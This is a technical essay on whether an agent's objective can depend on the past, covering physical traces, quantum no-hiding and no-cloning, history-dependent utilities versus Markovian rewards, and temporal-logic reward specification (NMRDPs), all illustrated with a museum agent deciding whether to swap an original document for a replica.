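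Real surroundings also carry information away. Hartle considers a dust grain in intergalactic space. About $10^{11}$ photons of background radiation scatter off it every second, and their states become correlated with its position. Anyone who hasn't prepared in advance to catch these photons can't catch them later, even in principle, because they leave at the speed of light. A closed system that contains the museum must therefore also contain everything that light from the museum has reached. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, point out that most known systems are not even approximately isolated, since the Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space. Even perfect knowledge of every atom in the museum may therefore not be enough to work out its past.

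Examining the sheet more closely doesn't help either if the replica is perfect. Braunstein and Pati prove a "no-hiding theorem" in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*. Suppose a process leaves a system in the same final state whatever quantum state it started in. If the evolution is unitary (the quantum form of invertibility), the information about the starting state lies entirely in the rest of the world. *Experimental Test of Quantum No-Hiding Theorem* (2010) reports a test on a single quantum bit. The experimenters randomised the bit and recovered the missing information from the other bits in the apparatus.

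The theorem covers arbitrary quantum states, but "keep or swap" is an ordinary classical bit, which can be hidden in more ways. Braunstein and Pati's example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key to decide which bits of a message to flip. Neither the encrypted message nor the key alone contains any information about the original message, which exists only in the correlation between them. The random bits in the toy world work the same way, so telling the two pasts apart may require examining several things in the surroundings together.

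### Whether the laws are invertible

In quantum theory, the closest counterpart to the formula comes from the decoherent histories approach, which assigns probabilities to sequences of coarse-grained events when interference between them is negligible. Halliwell (1999), in *Somewhere in the Universe*, starts from a known result for a system that begins in a pure state, one with no statistical uncertainty about which quantum state it is. For each history $\alpha$ there is then a possible measurement $R_\alpha$ at the final time whose outcome is perfectly correlated with that history, so that $p(\alpha) = \mathrm{Tr}(R_\alpha\, \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the final state. Multiplying by utilities and adding up gives

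$$\sum_\alpha U(\alpha)\, p(\alpha) = \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Big[\sum_\alpha U(\alpha) R_\alpha\Big] \rho\Big),$$

and the operator in square brackets plays the role of $\tilde U_t$. If the initial state is mixed, meaning that it includes statistical uncertainty, Halliwell shows that the correlation is necessarily imperfect. Even a perfect record may be useless to an agent. According to *Aspects of the Decoherent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, the information is recorded somewhere, but not necessarily in any particular subsystem. *Continuous measurements, quantum trajectories, and decoherent histories* adds that the measurement needed to read it might be impossibly difficult.

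Hartle points out that the present quantum state is enough to predict the future, but inferring the past generally also requires the initial state of the universe. This is compatible with Halliwell's result, because the initial state determines which measurement counts as $R_\alpha$. The records exist, but an agent that knew only the present state couldn't work out how to read them. A complete formula for $\tilde U_t$ would therefore have to include a theory of how the universe began.

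Under some interpretations of quantum mechanics, physical evolution isn't invertible. If measurement collapses the quantum state, an electron whose spin is measured as "up" ends in the state "up" whether it started there or in a combination of up and down called a superposition, so different pasts can lead to the same present. Hartle similarly points out that in the Copenhagen formulation, the present state of a measured system doesn't fix which measurements people made on it, or when. Black holes raise a separate doubt, because Stephen Hawking calculated that the radiation they give off doesn't depend on what fell in. Braunstein and Pati conclude that either this calculation or unitarity must fail.

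These doubts matter for the claim that every utility over histories equals a function of the present state. They matter less for a burned document, because physical laws that lose some information can still leave plenty of traces in the ash. Bennett ranks information by how permanent it is. The least permanent is the path of a particle through an interferometer, a device that splits a beam and recombines it. No record of that path remains anywhere once the experiment is over. Then come secrets known to a few people and texts that were once public, such as the lost literature of antiquity. The most permanent are facts that exist in so many copies that nobody could suppress them. A secret swap is at first known to only a few people, and unless someone writes it down, it will probably be lost, like that literature.

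### Whether a replica can be physically perfect

The museum example stipulates a perfect replica, and one theorem seems to forbid it. The no-cloning theorem, as *Masking quantum information is impossible* (2016) states it, says that nobody can perfectly copy the information in arbitrary pure quantum states. The proof is short. A universal copier would have to turn $|\psi\rangle|0\rangle$ into $|\psi\rangle|\psi\rangle$ for every state $|\psi\rangle$. Suppose it works for the states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. Quantum evolution is linear, so if the input is the superposition $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, the output is $\alpha|00\rangle + \beta|11\rangle$. Two real copies would be

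$$\alpha^2|00\rangle + \alpha\beta|01\rangle + \alpha\beta|10\rangle + \beta^2|11\rangle,$$

which is the same only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero.

The no-cloning theorem rules out a machine that can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state, but it allows one that copies a known set of distinguishable states, such as $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. A forger needs nothing more to reproduce the text, pigments and paper fibres as finely as a museum can measure them. The theorem also doesn't help an expert who compares the sheet with the original, because nobody recorded the original's exact quantum state, and the state of a warm sheet of paper changes constantly.

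The no-cloning theorem doesn't forbid an exact replica in the museum's case, because the agent destroys the original and ends up with one sheet. Quantum teleportation does something similar on a small scale. The sender and receiver share an entangled pair of particles. The sender makes a measurement and transmits the result, which the receiver uses to reconstruct the unknown state. That state no longer exists at the sender's end. Nobody can do this with a sheet of paper, but in principle the result could match the original in every physical respect. Since particles of one kind are indistinguishable, no atom in the new sheet would carry a mark of where it came from. The difference between "keep" and "swap" would then have to lie outside the sheet, for example in the sender's equipment.

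### How usable traces form

People draw reliable conclusions about the past all the time without knowing any microstate. Rovelli (2022), in *Memory and Entropy*, asks why the world contains so many traces, and uses a simple model to answer. Heavy balls fly around a room in which pendulums hang almost still. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging until friction stops it. Someone who sees a single pendulum swinging can infer that a ball hit it earlier. Rovelli calls the balls the environment, with temperature $T_e$, and the pendulums the memory, with temperature $T_m$. He argues that three conditions are sufficient for traces:

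- The systems are separate enough that they take longer to reach a common temperature than the whole period considered, $\tau_{em} > t_{\text{tot}}$.
- The environment starts out hotter than the memory, $T_e > T_m$.
- The memory returns to equilibrium slowly, so that $\tau_m > t_m$, where $t_m$ is how long the trace has to last.

When the sheet burns, the flame is the hot system and the incinerator is the cold one. A scorch mark on the brick can last for years, while the warm air disperses within minutes.

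A trace also has a cost in entropy. If an amount of energy $\Delta E$ passes to the memory and dissipates there, entropy rises by about

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\Delta E}{T_m} - \frac{\Delta E}{T_e},$$

and Rovelli argues that the information stored must be less than $\Delta S / k$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This limit is very generous. A flame at 900 kelvin that gives one joule to brick at 300 kelvin raises entropy enough to pay for more than $10^{20}$ bits, and the museum needs one. Provenance usually disappears because traces fade or people clear them away, not because storing it costs too much.

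Parrondo (2026), in *Is entropy objective?*, argues that the entropy increase depends on the whole cycle of creating, copying and erasing information. He considers a magnet with $N$ randomly magnetised regions whose pattern someone copies to a second magnet. Entropy rises by at least $Nk \ln 2$ if the magnets are separated before they are erased, but it need not rise if they are erased while still in contact. The reverse of erasing them after separation would be two separate magnets acquiring the same random pattern by chance, which has probability $2^{-N}$. Similarly, a footprint is evidence of a particular shoe because its pattern is very unlikely to match the sole by chance.

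Hartle defines a record without mentioning causes or writing. A present fact is a record of an event if, given present data, the event has probability close to 1:

$$p(\alpha_0, t \mid \mathrm{pd}, t_0) \approx 1.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the event, $t$ is its time, and pd is the data at the present time $t_0$. This covers catalogue entries, physical traces and even some facts about the future. Hartle's example, from a 1997 talk, is a table of the lunar eclipses of 2010. Most records are of the past because many of them form in irreversible processes, such as the impact that leaves a crater.

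By this definition, a trace is not always a record. If the incinerator burns nothing else, ash in it is a record of the swap. Suppose instead that the staff also burn packing paper there on half of all days, and that "keep" and "swap" were equally likely beforehand. Finding ash then raises the probability of a swap only to ⅔.

The inference also assumes that the incinerator started empty, which corresponds to the toy world's assumption that $e$ started at 0. Wolpert and Kipper call this kind of starting condition a ready state. Checking it seems to require an earlier record, which needs its own ready state, and so on. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer stop the regress with the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) explains that without such an assumption, statistical reasoning from the present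 coarse-grained state works the same way in both directions of time, so it implies that entropy was probably higher in the past too and that our memories and records are probably wrong. An agent that reasoned like this would conclude that the ash had probably come together by chance.

Wolpert and Kipper think Albert and Loewer's explanation is incomplete because it relies on systems whose entropy increases, while people also have good records of systems whose entropy doesn't, such as the weather. In their own account, a process that raises total entropy first puts the memory system into a ready state. On either account, an agent that reads traces needs some assumption about how the recording device started out, and later sensor readings alone can't supply it.

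### Which variables and records to keep

Coarse-graining depends partly on choices a designer can change. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, argues that a system's macroscopic variables are the ones through which it interacts with other systems. A box of air with an ordinary piston has an entropy function based on volume. If the box instead has two pistons, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and one with a filter that lets nitrogen through, the same air has a different relevant entropy function. Likewise, a camera in the incinerator would make the ash a variable in the agent's world, and a predictive model would distinguish the two pasts until somebody swept up the ash.

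To preserve the distinction after that, the designer has to make the agent store it as a separate variable or keep an external record that the agent can consult. The physics suggests that a good record starts in a known blank state, is separate from the object, and fades slowly. It also has to be in place before the event. Reading one bit in the incinerator is enough on the day of the swap, but a year later that bit may be spread over more particles than anyone could measure. An agent that starts work in an old museum has missed most of the events that matter, so it also needs an initial estimate of each object's provenance.

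The invertibility argument doesn't supply an objective for such an agent, because it applies equally to every utility over histories, including one that rewards burning originals. To write down $\tilde U_t$ for the museum, a designer would first have to decide which microscopic histories count as "the signer touched this sheet" and assign values to them. The inverse dynamics would then only translate those decisions into a function of the present state, which nobody could evaluate.

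## Assigning utility to histories instead of states

If the present state doesn't reveal an object's past, a designer can use a history-dependent utility function $U(h)$, which can rank "keep" above "swap" even though both lead to the merged state $m$. Standard decision theory allows this. Its central theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, applies to agents that choose between gambles over outcomes, and an outcome can be a state, a history or anything else the agent has preferences about.

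### Histories as outcomes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the theorem with finite histories of observations and actions as the outcomes. It assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
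- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent that meets these conditions ranks gambles by their expected utility, $\sum_h P(h)\,U(h)$, for some function $U$. Doubling every value of $U$, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change the agent's choices.

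None of the conditions refers to a history's final state. In the museum, let $U$ be 100 for a history in which the original stays in the case and 0 for one in which the agent swaps it, plus any money the agent saves. "Keep" then scores 100 and "swap" 0.01, so the agent keeps the document. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), earlier writers had only hinted at a general class of such utility functions for reinforcement learning, and its definition of their optimal policies seems to be the first rigorous one.

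What counts as a history still matters. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals defined over the agent's observations from goals defined over the designer's observations, which may include more. A designer with a camera in the storeroom could penalise an exchange that the agent never sees. To penalise an exchange that nobody sees, $U$ has to take the history of the world as its input.

The four conditions exclude some attitudes towards originals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards can't encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values, and $U(h)$ has the same limitation. A curator who considers a relic and a sum of money incomparable violates completeness, and one who would accept no risk to the original, however small, for better lighting violates continuity.

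### When the past changes a decision

Even an agent with a history-dependent utility often has no use for the past when it makes a decision. Split the history at the present moment into a past $h$, which the agent can't change, and a future $f$, which it can. Suppose that utility is a sum of two terms,

$$U(h, f) = P(h) + F(f).$$

Then for any two futures $f$ and $f'$,

$$U(h, f) - U(h, f') = F(f) - F(f'),$$

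and the past term cancels.

Suppose a past swap lowers $P$ by 100, and the agent must now choose between repairing the roof, worth 5, and new lighting, worth 3. The options score −95 and −97 if the swap happened, and 5 and 3 if it didn't. Repairing the roof scores 2 more either way. An agent that puts the chance of a past swap at 30% subtracts 30 from both options, so its uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, and it would gain nothing by finding out whether the swap happened.

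The past term does affect the agent's choice before any swap has happened. The same utility gives 0 to "keep" and −99.99 to "swap", so the agent keeps the document and would accept a loss of up to 100 to stop somebody else from swapping it.

The value of a surviving object doesn't fit this sum, because its later value depends on what happened to it earlier. Suppose an original sheet and an identical replica hang side by side. A fire breaks out, and the agent can save only one.

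| | Save left sheet | Save right sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Original hangs on the left | 100 | 0 |
| Original hangs on the right | 0 | 100 |

No sum $P(h) + F(f)$ produces this table. Under any such sum, the two entries on one diagonal would have the same total as the two on the other, but here the totals are 200 and 0. The right action now depends on the past, so information about the past has value. An agent that knows nothing about where the original hangs can expect 50 whichever sheet it saves. With a record that is right nine times in ten, it can expect 90, so the record is worth up to 40 units of utility to it.

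### Whether every behaviour maximises something

One problem with letting a utility function give any number to any history is that every behaviour then maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's therefore don't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) disputes his conclusion but illustrates his premise with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature could have a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever it does.

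The construction is easy to write down. Take any policy $\pi$ and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one that } \pi \text{ would take,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always scores 1, the maximum, whether the policy is to guard originals, burn them, or swap them on Tuesdays. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that whatever an agent has been observed to do, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history highest.

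Assigning utility to histories also undermines arguments that an agent is exploitable. Suppose an agent pays €1 each time to move a sheet from gallery A to B, then to C, then back to A. If its utility depends only on where the sheet is and how much money is left, the agent has wasted €3. If its utility depends on histories, it may value moving the sheet through all three galleries, so the €3 was not necessarily wasted.

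Markovian rewards also have this problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. A designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy picks in each state and 0 for all others. Utilities over histories allow the same construction for policies that depend on the past.

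One reply is to restrict the class of utility functions in advance. Suppose $U$ may depend only on money and on how many days the original stays in the case, with each day worth the same unknown amount $v$. Suppose also that swaps are irreversible and that every offer to pay for one comes as a surprise. If the agent refuses 10 with 20 days left, then $v$ is at least 0.5. If it later accepts 3 with 10 days left, then $v$ is at most 0.3. No utility function in the class fits both choices, so the agent does not have one. An unrestricted $U$ could fit both, for example by rewarding swaps made ten days before the end. The post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

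A designer chooses $U$ rather than inferring it from behaviour, so for the designer the objection means only that the theorem doesn't help with the choice. The hard part is finding a class of histories narrow enough to specify and wide enough to include the distinctions people care about. The usual restriction, to Markovian rewards summed over time, is too narrow to include the distinction between the two sheets.

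### What Markovian rewards cannot express

When Abel and colleagues prove that some orderings of trajectories have no Markovian reward, their example has the same structure as the fire. The agent acts once in state $s_0$ and once in state $s_1$, and each time it can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$. The good trajectories use each action once, so their returns are

$$R(s_0, a_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_2) \quad\text{and}\quad R(s_0, a_2) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1).$$

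The bad trajectories repeat an action, so theirs are

$$R(s_0, a_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) \quad\text{and}\quad R(s_0, a_2) + \gamma R(s_1, a_2).$$

The two good trajectories have the same total reward as the two bad ones, so no reward can place both good trajectories above both bad ones. In the museum, the agent would hang the original on the left or right in $s_0$ and save the left or right sheet in $s_1$. These two actions have to match, whereas those in the proof have to differ, but swapping the action labels in one state removes this difference.

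Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment with fixed states, deterministic policies and a deterministic reward. Even if the discount rate or the transition probabilities are changed, no reward works for the example. To see how often a suitable reward is missing, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. A reward that protects provenance in one museum might therefore fail in another.

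Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible set of policies. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a designer can express any set of policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others.

Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for a Markovian reward to express it. Their target is the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a received reward. They define goals as preferences over gambles on histories, and they count one policy as better than another if the histories it produces are preferable at every length beyond some point. They then add one condition to the original four, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ be the gamble $A$ with one extra step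 $t$, an observation and an action, placed before it. In terms of utilities, the condition is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. An earlier step can therefore add a constant and shrink the differences in utility between possible continuations, but it can never reverse them. In the additive case, $\gamma(t) = 1$ and the past cancels when continuations are compared.

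The two sheets violate the new condition. Let $A$ be "save left" and $B$ be "save right". If $t$ is "hang the original on the left", the left-hand side of the equation is 100. If $t$ is "hang the original on the right", it is −100. The single number $u(A) - u(B)$ would have to be positive in one case and negative in the other. Bowling and colleagues find that the example from the proof, in which the two actions have to differ, violates the condition in the same way. In another example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. These policies produce identical histories, so the new framework doesn't allow a preference between them. For the same reason, $U(h)$ can't represent a preference about how the agent would treat a relic that never arrives.

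Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that a learning agent in a complex environment may never find the best policy, so the ranking of the rest matters. They study three kinds of task, keeping the states, actions, transitions and discount rate fixed.

A single Markovian reward can express a task with several objectives only if the overall goal is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a museum holds the archives of two communities, can conserve one archive a year, and wants the less well served community to do as well as possible. The archive it should conserve next depends on which ones it conserved before, so the best policy may need to depend on past choices.

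Other tasks involve aversion to risk, which economists usually model with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount rate is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can produce a return that is related in this way to another Markovian reward's return over all possible trajectories. It can only rescale and shift the other return. Suppose the museum has two original letters by the same hand, so rescuing the first is worth 1 and rescuing the second adds only 0.2. If another exhibit worth 0.5 is also at risk, the agent should save a letter when it has none yet and the exhibit when it already has a letter. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work on "stock-augmented" decisions, in which the agent can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a set range. In the museum example, it would be enough for the agent to keep a running total of rescued letters.

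Some attitudes to risk can't be represented by any $U(h)$. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and wants a high average total with low variance. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember what that was. They attribute the failure to represent this goal to a violation of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, but a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of 4 per unit of variance, the agent prefers a guaranteed total of 2 to a guaranteed total of 1, but prefers a coin toss between 1 and 0 to one between 2 and 0.

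Skalse and Abate call their third kind of task modal because it depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to remain able to return to the starting state. Similarly, a museum might want it to always be possible to tell the original from the replica, whether or not anyone runs the test. In a known environment, a designer can list the states that meet this requirement and reward those, but a museum with different laboratory equipment would need a new list. No ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference.

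Rewards with several components can express more than scalar rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markovian reward characterises it. In the example of the two sheets, suppose one score adds 1 for hanging the original on the left and subtracts 1 for saving the left sheet, and a second score is the negative of the first. Without discounting, both scores are at least zero only when the saved sheet is the original. But this scheme fails if the scores are averaged and someone else hangs the original at random, because an agent that saved the wrong sheet every time would average zero on both scores and pass. Bowling and colleagues add that multidimensional rewards gain their extra power by violating at least one of the axioms.

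### The full history as the state

In principle, a designer can avoid all the failures that arise from forgetting by making the whole history the state. Bowling and colleagues give the reward that goes with it. When step $t$ follows history $h$, pay the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new step added at the end. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. This reward is Markovian on the new states, since each state contains everything the reward needs. In the fire, saving the left sheet pays 100 in the state that includes "hung on the left" and 0 in the state that includes "hung on the right".

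When the state includes the full history, two different histories never lead to the same state, so the environment becomes a tree. This also gets around the theorem about nonlinear transformations of returns. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, a designer who knows the environment in detail can choose a reward whose return is any given function of another reward's return.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With $k$ combinations of observation and action per step, there are $k^n$ histories of length $n$. If the museum agent has three possible observations and two actions a day, there are 6 histories after one day, 36 after two, and about $2 \times 10^{23}$ after thirty. Storing the one history that actually happened takes only 78 bits for the thirty days. The hard part is working out what to do after every possible history. Learning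 is also harder, because no state ever recurs when each history counts as a separate state, so experience in one state helps in another only if the agent can generalise between them. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning.

Most of those histories differ in ways that don't affect the objective's value. Temporal logic can compactly express the differences that matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as holding just enough memory to make a non-Markovian reward Markovian again.

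Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory from the decision maker's preferences. The decision problem has a fixed number of steps and a Markovian physical state, but the decision maker's tastes and attitudes to risk may depend on the past. The preferences must be consistent over time, meaning that a plan that looks better in every possible next state also looks better now. Two histories share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other, and the histories still match after any shared next step. Under some technical conditions, any other memory that supports the same step-by-step evaluation must separate at least the histories that this one separates.

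For the two sheets, this memory is a single bit that records where the original hangs. In other cases, the memory can be larger than the agent needs to make its decisions. For example, the utility might also subtract 1 for every past day the museum was closed, even though nothing later depends on those days. The agent should then make the same choices after three closed days as after five, but every plan is worth 2 less after five, so Haskell's construction distinguishes the two histories. After $n$ days, the memory must include a count of closed days, which can take up to $n + 1$ values. An agent that only needs to choose well can drop this count because it cancels out when comparing plans.

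## Writing historical conditions in temporal logic

Writing historical conditions in temporal logic goes back to the 1996 paper in which Bacchus and colleagues introduced NMRDPs. The designer writes a condition in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "once" and "since", and assigns it a reward. An algorithm then adds enough history to each state to check the condition there. Bacchus and colleagues chose a logic of the past because they thought rewards should depend on what has already happened.

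### Four operators for the past

The logic starts from propositions, statements that are true or false in each state. For the museum, let "doc" be true when a document is in the case, "sign" when somebody signs that document during the current step, and "swap" when somebody exchanges it during the current step. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. At step $n$ of a history $s_0, \dots, s_n$, their truth conditions are:

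| Formula | True at step $n$ if |
|---|---|
| prev φ (previously) | $n > 0$ and φ was true at step $n-1$ |
| once φ | φ was true at some step from 0 to $n$ |
| always φ (always so far) | φ was true at every step from 0 to $n$ |
| φ since ψ | ψ was true at some step $i \le n$, and φ was true at every step after $i$, up to and including $n$ |

Step 0 has no predecessor, so "prev φ" and "prev ¬φ" are both false there.

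A reward function is a list of formulas $\varphi_i$ with numbers $r_i$. At each step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true:

$$R(s_0, \dots, s_n) = \sum_{i\,:\,\varphi_i \text{ true at } n} r_i.$$

Small changes in a formula can change what the agent has reason to do. Let $G$ mean "the robot delivers coffee" and $C$ mean "somebody asks for coffee", and suppose the robot is rewarded whenever the chosen formula is true. With $G$, it is rewarded for every delivery. With "$G$ ∧ once $C$", it is rewarded for every delivery after the first request, so one request can lead to any number of rewards. With "$G$ ∧ prev (¬$G$ since $C$)", it is rewarded only for the first delivery after a request.

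### Provenance conditions and the missing past

Two conditions the museum might use are

- never swapped so far: always ¬swap
- not swapped since it was signed: ¬swap since sign

With a reward of 1 for "doc ∧ always ¬swap", the agent keeps the document and also makes the right choice in the fire. If the signer later signs the replica, the "since" condition becomes true again, whereas "always ¬swap" stays false permanently.

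Both formulas need "swap" to be a proposition in the state, because histories as Bacchus and colleagues define them don't include actions. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) removes this restriction by adding one proposition for each action, but the agent still needs a sensor or a report to detect a swap made by someone else.

Now suppose the signing took place in 1863 and the agent's history begins in 2026. "¬swap since sign" requires a step in the history at which "sign" was true. There is none, so the formula is false at every step. The agent gets 0 whether it keeps or swaps the sheet, and it again swaps for any small gain. "Always ¬swap", by contrast, is true at step 0 regardless of what happened before. If a thief exchanged the sheet the week before the agent started, the agent will guard the forgery as if it were the original.

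The designer can repair the "since" condition by making "sign" true in the start state. The formula is then true at step 0 and stays true until someone exchanges the sheet. This treats the signing as if it had happened at step 0, so the designer is assuming that nobody exchanged the sheet between 1863 and 2026. The designer can't check that assumption within the logic and has to rely on the catalogue or an expert. If it is wrong, every later reward for this sheet is wrong too.

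In a later version of the method, described in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) store the truth of temporal formulas in added variables. They prove that each variable continues to match its formula if all the variables are correct at time 0, which makes the same dependence on initial values explicit.

### Regression

To check a formula without storing the whole history, the agent needs to know how its truth now depends on its truth one step earlier. Regression gives that rule. For a formula φ and a current state $s$, $\text{Regr}(\varphi, s)$ is the formula that must have been true at the previous step for φ to be true now. Writing ⊤ for "true" and ⊥ for "false", the rules are

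$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Regr}(p, s) &= \top \text{ if } p \text{ is true in } s, \text{ and } \bot \text{ otherwise}\\
\text{Regr}(\neg\varphi, s) &= \neg\text{Regr}(\varphi, s)\\
\text{Regr}(\varphi \wedge \psi, s) &= \text{Regr}(\varphi, s) \wedge \text{Regr}(\psi, s)\\
\text{Regr}(\text{prev } \varphi, s) &= \varphi\\
\text{Regr}(\varphi \text{ since } \psi, s) &= \text{Regr}(\psi, s) \vee \big(\text{Regr}(\varphi, s) \wedge (\varphi \text{ since } \psi)\big)
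\end{aligned}$$

where $p$ is a proposition. "Once φ" means the same as "⊤ since φ", and "always φ" the same as "¬once ¬φ", so they need no rules of their own.

Let $f$ be "¬swap since sign". There are three cases:

- If somebody signs the sheet at this step, the result is ⊤, so $f$ is true whatever happened before.
- If somebody exchanges the sheet and nobody signs it, the result is ⊥, so nothing in the past can make $f$ true.
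- If neither happens, the result is $f$ itself, so $f$ is true now exactly if it was true one step ago.

A single bit is therefore enough to keep track of $f$, however long the history becomes.

### Labelling states with the history they need

The expansion algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues turns an NMRDP into an ordinary Markov decision process. Each new state consists of an original state, called the base state, and a label, which is a formula that is true of the history so far. The algorithm has three phases:

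1. For each base state, collect the formulas that could matter for present or future rewards. Taking every subformula of the reward formulas always works.
2. Give each possible start state the label that is true of a history containing only that state. Then go through its possible successors, use regression to find the one label that fits each of them, and add any labelled state that is new. Continue until no new ones appear. The transition probabilities stay the same, and each labelled state pays for the reward formulas that its label makes true.
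3. If necessary, merge labelled states that the rewards don't require to be separate.

Their worked example is the reward formula "$Q$ ∧ prev prev $P$", which means "$Q$ now and $P$ two steps ago". $P$ and $Q$ are the only propositions, so there are four base states, and every state can follow every other. If $Q$ is false, there is no reward now, so it doesn't matter whether $P$ was true two steps ago. Whether $P$ was true one step ago still matters, because $Q$ may be true at the next step. If $Q$ is true, the value of $P$ at both earlier steps matters.

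| Base states | What the label records | Labels for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ false (two states) | prev $P$ | 2 | 4 |
| $Q$ true (two states) | prev $P$ and prev prev $P$ | 4 | 8 |

The 4 base states become 12. Suppose the agent is in the base state where $P$ and $Q$ are both true, with the label "¬prev $P$ ∧ prev prev $P$". It earns the reward there. If it then moves to the state where $P$ is false and $Q$ is true, the new label is "prev $P$ ∧ ¬prev prev $P$", and it earns nothing. The agent can work out the new label from the old label and the two base states, so it never has to look further back.

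The count of 12 applies when each reward depends on a single state. If a reward may also depend on the next state, 8 labelled states are enough, because a label that records "prev $P$" determines whether moving to a state with $Q$ is rewarded.

In the museum, the algorithm splits the merged state $m$ only if the start state is set up correctly. Suppose the reward formula is $f$ and nobody can sign the sheet any more. If the start label is ¬$f$, every later label is also ¬$f$, so $m$ remains a single state with a reward of 0. If the designer makes "sign" true at the start, the algorithm splits $m$ into two states, labelled $f$ and ¬$f$, which correspond to $O$ and $C$.

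Bacchus and colleagues prove that the algorithm produces an equivalent process. Any policy for the labelled states has the same value as the corresponding history-dependent policy for the original problem, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other. The proof assumes that the agent always knows which base state it is in, so the guarantee doesn't cover exchanges that the agent fails to notice.

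### How many labels a condition needs

If $L$ is the total length of the reward formulas, each base state gets at most $2^L$ labels. Some formulas need exponentially many. If a reward is given whenever $P$ was true exactly $n$ steps ago, the agent has to remember whether $P$ was true at each of the last $n$ steps, because each of these values determines a different future reward. This takes $2^n$ labels. If the museum pays for an event 30 days after it happened, each base state needs about a billion labels.

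"Never" and "since" conditions need much less memory, at one bit each. But the number of labels multiplies across objects, so a hundred sheets with a separate condition for each can require $2^{100}$ of them, about $10^{30}$. The 1997 method avoids writing these out by adding yes-or-no variables to a description that already consists of variables. It never adds more variables than the formulas have temporal operators, so a hundred "never swapped" conditions add a hundred variables. There are still just as many possible states, but some planning algorithms can ignore variables that don't affect the best policy. Bacchus and colleagues warn that this won't always make planning efficient.

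A variant of the standard algorithm for minimising finite automata can also reduce the labelled process to the fewest states, in time polynomial in its size before reduction. Alternatively, the first phase can choose formulas more sparingly, so that the process is minimal from the start. In the worst case, that phase then takes exponentially many rounds and the sets of formulas grow double-exponentially.

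In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) built the first reported implementation and tested these options. Using all subformulas was often ten times slower than the sparing method, and shrinking the result afterwards hardly helped, because most of the time went into building the large process. The sparing method doesn't always give the smallest process when there are several reward formulas. Suppose the museum earns a reward of 1 for each of two exhibits that was on show yesterday. If only one was on show, the total is 1 whichever it was, but the method gives the two cases different labels even when all later rewards are the same. In three of their four hand-built test domains, the number of unnecessary labels grew with the number of such formulas.

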